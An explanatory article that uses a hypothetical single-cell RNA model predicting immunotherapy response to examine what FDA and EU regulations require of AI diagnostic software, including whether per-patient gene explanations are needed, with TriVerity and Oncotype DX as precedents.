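A company usually has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell software that guides treatment. Suppose the software predicts whether a patient's tumour will respond to an immune checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that helps immune cells attack cancer. A hospital laboratory sequences RNA from single cells in a biopsy and uploads the counts. A foundation model turns the cells into embeddings, and a classifier uses them to calculate the probability of a response. The doctor receives this probability with a list of the ten genes that contributed most to it. No such product appears to be on the market, but American and European rules already settle much of what the company would have to show, and neither set of rules clearly requires the gene list.

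### The exemption for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device unless an exemption applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. A company that can explain its software's results well might therefore hope to avoid FDA review.

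To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

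The tumour software almost certainly fails because of its input. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, lists genetic sequences from modern sequencing machines as an example of a "pattern". It also classes as a device an example of software that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved treatments. The guidance does not mention RNA counts, so applying it to them is an inference, but a strong one, because laboratories get these counts by sequencing copies of the RNA and matching each sequence to a gene.

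Software that starts from a finished test result is more likely to be exempt from FDA review. For example, the FDA would exempt software in which a doctor enters the result of an authorised test for EGFR mutations in lung cancer and sees a list of matching approved drugs. In that case, an FDA-authorised device has already interpreted the sample. A company could not avoid review by splitting a gene-expression test into two programs, because the one that turned RNA counts into a prediction would still be a device.

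For the condition about independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language explanation of the algorithm, its data and its validation, along with information about the individual patient, such as missing inputs. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it fails the condition because doctors cannot tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

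A gene list would help only with the key variables. Even then, the FDA wants recommendations to be based on information that clinicians can understand independently, and few oncologists know what most genes do. The agency adds that some developers may need to run usability tests. These tests could show whether doctors understand a gene list, but not whether the list accurately reflects how the model reached its result.

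The software must meet every condition, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would not exempt it. This seems reasonable, because a doctor who understood the list still could not check whether the laboratory had prepared and sequenced the cells properly. The position of AI in general is less clear. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions.

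### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

As a device, the software would normally need FDA authorisation before the company could sell it. The agency set out what an application should contain in a draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Much of this information should also appear in the labelling, which includes the instructions for users. The FDA (2025) recommends covering these topics, among others:

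| Topic | What the labelling should describe | Example for the tumour software |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Sources, sites, sample size, demographics and how experts determined the right answers | The number of patients, and who judged from scans whether they had responded |
| Performance | Validation data and accuracy, with confidence intervals | The share of responders that the software identified |
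| Subgroups | Accuracy by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment | Results for each sequencing machine |
| Limits | All known limitations | Few training patients with a rare type of tumour |
| Monitoring | Tools and instructions, where users need to monitor performance | A check for shifts in the scores after a change of sequencing kit |

The examples in the right-hand column, which are not the FDA's, show how closely the recommendations match the known weaknesses of single-cell models, especially batch effects.

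Subgroup results would be the hardest to supply. Suppose the company validates its software on 200 patients, of whom 60 respond to treatment, and one sequencing machine processed a tenth of the samples. That machine's samples might include only six responders. If the software identified five of them, its sensitivity would be 83%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to almost 100%, even with thousands of cells per patient.

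The recommended labelling should give a high-level description of the model's methods and architecture and explain what the output means, but it does not include reasons for each patient's result. If the manufacturer adds a visualisation or another measure to give the output context, the labelling should explain that too. This would apply to the company's gene list if it chose to provide one. An appendix offers further ideas on transparency for manufacturers to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, so the document could not legally oblige the company to explain each prediction, but the agency can ask for more information when it reviews a particular device.

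The FDA warns that AI devices can be hard to understand because many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match a plausible biological mechanism. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes that the agency considers transparency and explainability important for showing that a device is safe and effective. But the agency's detailed recommendations mostly concern how the device performs and whether users could misunderstand it.

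If the company fine-tunes its model on data from new patients, the old accuracy figures and explanations may no longer apply. The FDA encourages manufacturers to consider a predetermined change control plan, in which they describe planned changes and seek authorisation for them in advance. For the tumour software, such a plan should include repeating the tests of both accuracy and the gene list.

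The FDA has not finalised the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as a second-tier item, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it became a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version may differ, so a company preparing an application now should discuss its plans with the agency early.

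In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI that changes little for this product. According to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI*, the paper does not set policy and concerns devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. A classifier that calculates a probability from Geneformer embeddings probably falls outside that definition, but a version built on Cell2Sentence, which uses a language model to write its answer, might fall within it.

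### Tests that a laboratory runs itself

The company could also keep the software in its own laboratory and have hospitals send in their biopsies. US laboratories have long offered tests of their own design without FDA authorisation. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring these tests under its device requirements, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

Such a laboratory still needs certification under CLIA, which covers the quality of its testing but not whether a result predicts how a patient will respond to a drug. An opaque model might reach patients this way with less evidence than the FDA would want, although insurers may demand more before they pay. It is uncertain how far this route shields the software part of a test from FDA review.

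Hospitals that build their own models face similar uncertainty. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### The European rules

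In the European Union, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation already applies to software that interprets data from patients' samples. The tumour software would probably belong to class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, because it guides cancer treatment. An independent organisation called a notified body would have to assess it before the company could sell it. The EU has extended deadlines for older tests, but a new product has to comply from the start.

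The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that what the test measures is scientifically linked to the patient's condition, that the test measures it correctly, and that the results match what happens in patients. The instructions for use must also describe the mathematical approach used to calculate the result.

This last requirement was easier to apply to older tests. If a test adds up a few gene values, the company can print the formula in the instructions. The company could also describe a transformer with 316 million parameters in a page, including the attention calculation, but that would not help a doctor understand why it gave a particular patient a low score. The regulation does not specify how much detail is enough.

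The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, adds more direct requirements. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is part of, a product that needs an outside assessment under laws such as the diagnostics regulation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the hospitals and laboratories using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features the system has that help to explain its output.

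Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

It is unclear whether a probability without reasons would satisfy these articles. The company could argue that a doctor can interpret "30% chance of response" if the instructions show how often patients with that score responded. A stricter regulator might reply that a doctor needs to know something about the basis of a prediction to decide when to override it. The phrase "where applicable" favours the company, since it suggests that some high-risk systems will have no explanatory features to describe. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but in the 2024 text this right covers a separate list of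 uses that does not include diagnostic products.

The transparency and oversight requirements do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments effective 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Act as adopted in 2024 puts diagnostics in the second group, so the 2028 date should apply to the tumour software.

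### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

Specialists in laboratory medicine usually divide the evidence for a test into three parts. Analytical validity means that the test measures what it should and does so consistently. For the tumour software, the laboratory could split biopsies between two sequencing machines and check whether the predictions agree. Clinical validity means that the result matches the patient's condition or later outcome, so patients with high scores should respond to the drug more often than those with low scores. Clinical utility means that patients do better when their doctors use the test.

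A test can have clinical validity without much clinical utility. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would respond to a checkpoint inhibitor. The software labels 40 patients as unlikely to respond, and only four of them would have responded. The response rate is 10% in that group and 43% among the other 60, which is a useful difference.

If doctors gave the 40 patients a different treatment that worked for 10% of them, four would respond and the total would still be 30, the same as without the software. If the other treatment worked for 25%, ten would respond and the total would rise to 36. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so its benefit depends on what else doctors can offer. Side effects and cost also matter.

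### TriVerity

TriVerity, a blood test from Inflammatix, shows what evidence the FDA has accepted for a gene-expression test that uses machine learning. The FDA (2025) cleared it for adults who arrive in an emergency department with a suspected infection or sepsis, as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. TriVerity is not a single-cell test, and its classifiers are not foundation models.

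The test measures RNA from 29 genes that respond to infection or illness, plus three housekeeping genes for comparison. Two fixed classifiers turn these values into three scores, which show how likely the patient is to have a bacterial infection, to have a viral infection, and to need a ventilator, drugs to support blood pressure, or kidney replacement therapy within seven days. Each score falls into one of five bands, from very low to very high. The test takes about 30 minutes.

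The main study ran at 22 sites, all but one of them in the United States. It tested the infection scores on 1,222 patients and the severity score on 1,120. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA filings, gives these results:

| Score | AUROC | Affected patients outside the "very low" band | Unaffected patients outside the "very high" band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | 0.76 | 95.7% | 94.2% |
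| Viral infection | 0.83 | 88.7% | 97.7% |
| Severe illness | 0.78 | 91.8% | 98.7% |

The target for both kinds of infection was at least 95% in each of the last two columns, and Innolitics infers the same target for severe illness. Three of the six figures were below 95%. For example, 11.3% of patients with a viral infection had a "very low" viral score.

When the analysis included only patients whose diagnosis was certain, the AUROC of the infection scores rose to 0.83 for bacterial infection and 0.91 for viral infection, and all four infection figures in the last two columns met the target. But this analysis leaves out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, and doctors often need a test most for those patients.

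The bands are more useful to a doctor than the AUROC. In the full group, a "very high" bacterial score multiplied the odds of a bacterial infection by 5.24, and a "very low" score multiplied them by 0.16. If a doctor initially puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 40%, a "very high" score raises it to about 78% and a "very low" score lowers it to about 10%. The doctor can make this calculation without knowing how the classifier combines the genes.

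TriVerity's public filing lists every gene in the test but gives no weights or formula. It describes the result as three scores with their bands, without the genes that produced them. An expert could check whether a gene such as IFI27, which responds to interferon, makes sense in a test for viral infection. But nobody could use the filing's description to recalculate a patient's score or find out why it was high.

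The FDA therefore cleared a test without a public formula based on its measurements and its accuracy in patients. epocrates' *FDA clears first in-class test for rapid sepsis diagnosis* (2025) attributes the decision to this clinical study, which measured how well the scores matched diagnoses and later treatment. The study did not test whether patients did better when doctors saw the scores, so it is evidence of clinical validity, not clinical utility.

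TriVerity is an encouraging but limited precedent for the tumour software. It measures 32 RNA molecules with one type of cartridge on one instrument, and its classifiers do not change. The tumour software would depend on thousands of genes, how staff broke up the tissue, and perhaps several brands of sequencing machine, so the company would have many more sources of error to test.

### A score that anyone can calculate

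The 21-gene breast cancer score, sold as Oncotype DX, has a public formula. It helps doctors decide whether women with certain early breast cancers need chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment. Soonmyung Paik and colleagues published the calculation in 2004. The test measures 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes, and combines most of the cancer genes into groups:

S = 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

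The final score is 20 × (S − 6.7), with results below 0 set to 0 and those above 100 set to 100. Each extra unit of expression means roughly twice as much RNA. If the expression of all five proliferation genes doubles, starting above a minimum level, the score rises by 1.04 × 20, or about 21 points. If the expression of all four genes in the oestrogen group doubles, the score falls by about 7 points.

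This is a complete and faithful explanation of the score. A doctor could see that a patient's score was high mainly because of the proliferation genes and compare this with a pathologist's count of dividing cells. Other researchers could recalculate the score and check it for mistakes. An attribution list for the tumour software would look similar, but its contents would depend on the attribution method.

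The best evidence that the score helps patients, which the formula does not show, comes from TAILORx, a trial published in 2018. Researchers randomly assigned 6,711 women with scores from 11 to 25 to hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy. After nine years, 83.3% of the women on hormone treatment alone were alive without invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy. Most women with these scores could therefore safely avoid chemotherapy, although some of those aged 50 or under appeared to benefit from it.

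TAILORx would have been just as convincing if the formula had been secret, because patients benefited from its finding that some of them could skip chemotherapy. The tumour software would need a similar trial, such as one that randomly assigns patients with low scores to a checkpoint inhibitor or the best alternative.

### What an explanation can support

When a laboratory tests analytical validity, a gene list can help it locate a fault. If two halves of the same biopsy give different predictions, and the lists differ mainly in genes that respond to tissue handling, the laboratory knows which step to examine. But it finds the disagreement by repeating the measurement. A stable gene list does not establish analytical validity, because the same ten genes could appear both times while the predicted probability fell from 60% to 30%.

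An explanation can give some support to clinical validity, although even a sensible list of genes does not show how often the predictions are right. If the tumour software relies on genes that other studies have linked to the response to checkpoint inhibitors, this strengthens the case for the scientific link that the European regulation requires. An explanation can also suggest where the software might fail. If the most important genes are specific to lung tissue, the company should not assume that its results for lung cancer will hold for melanoma.

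Explanations can improve clinical utility only by changing what doctors or patients do, and the evidence is mixed on whether explanations from other medical AI improve doctors' decisions. The company would therefore need a trial comparing the software with and without its gene list to claim that the list helps patients.
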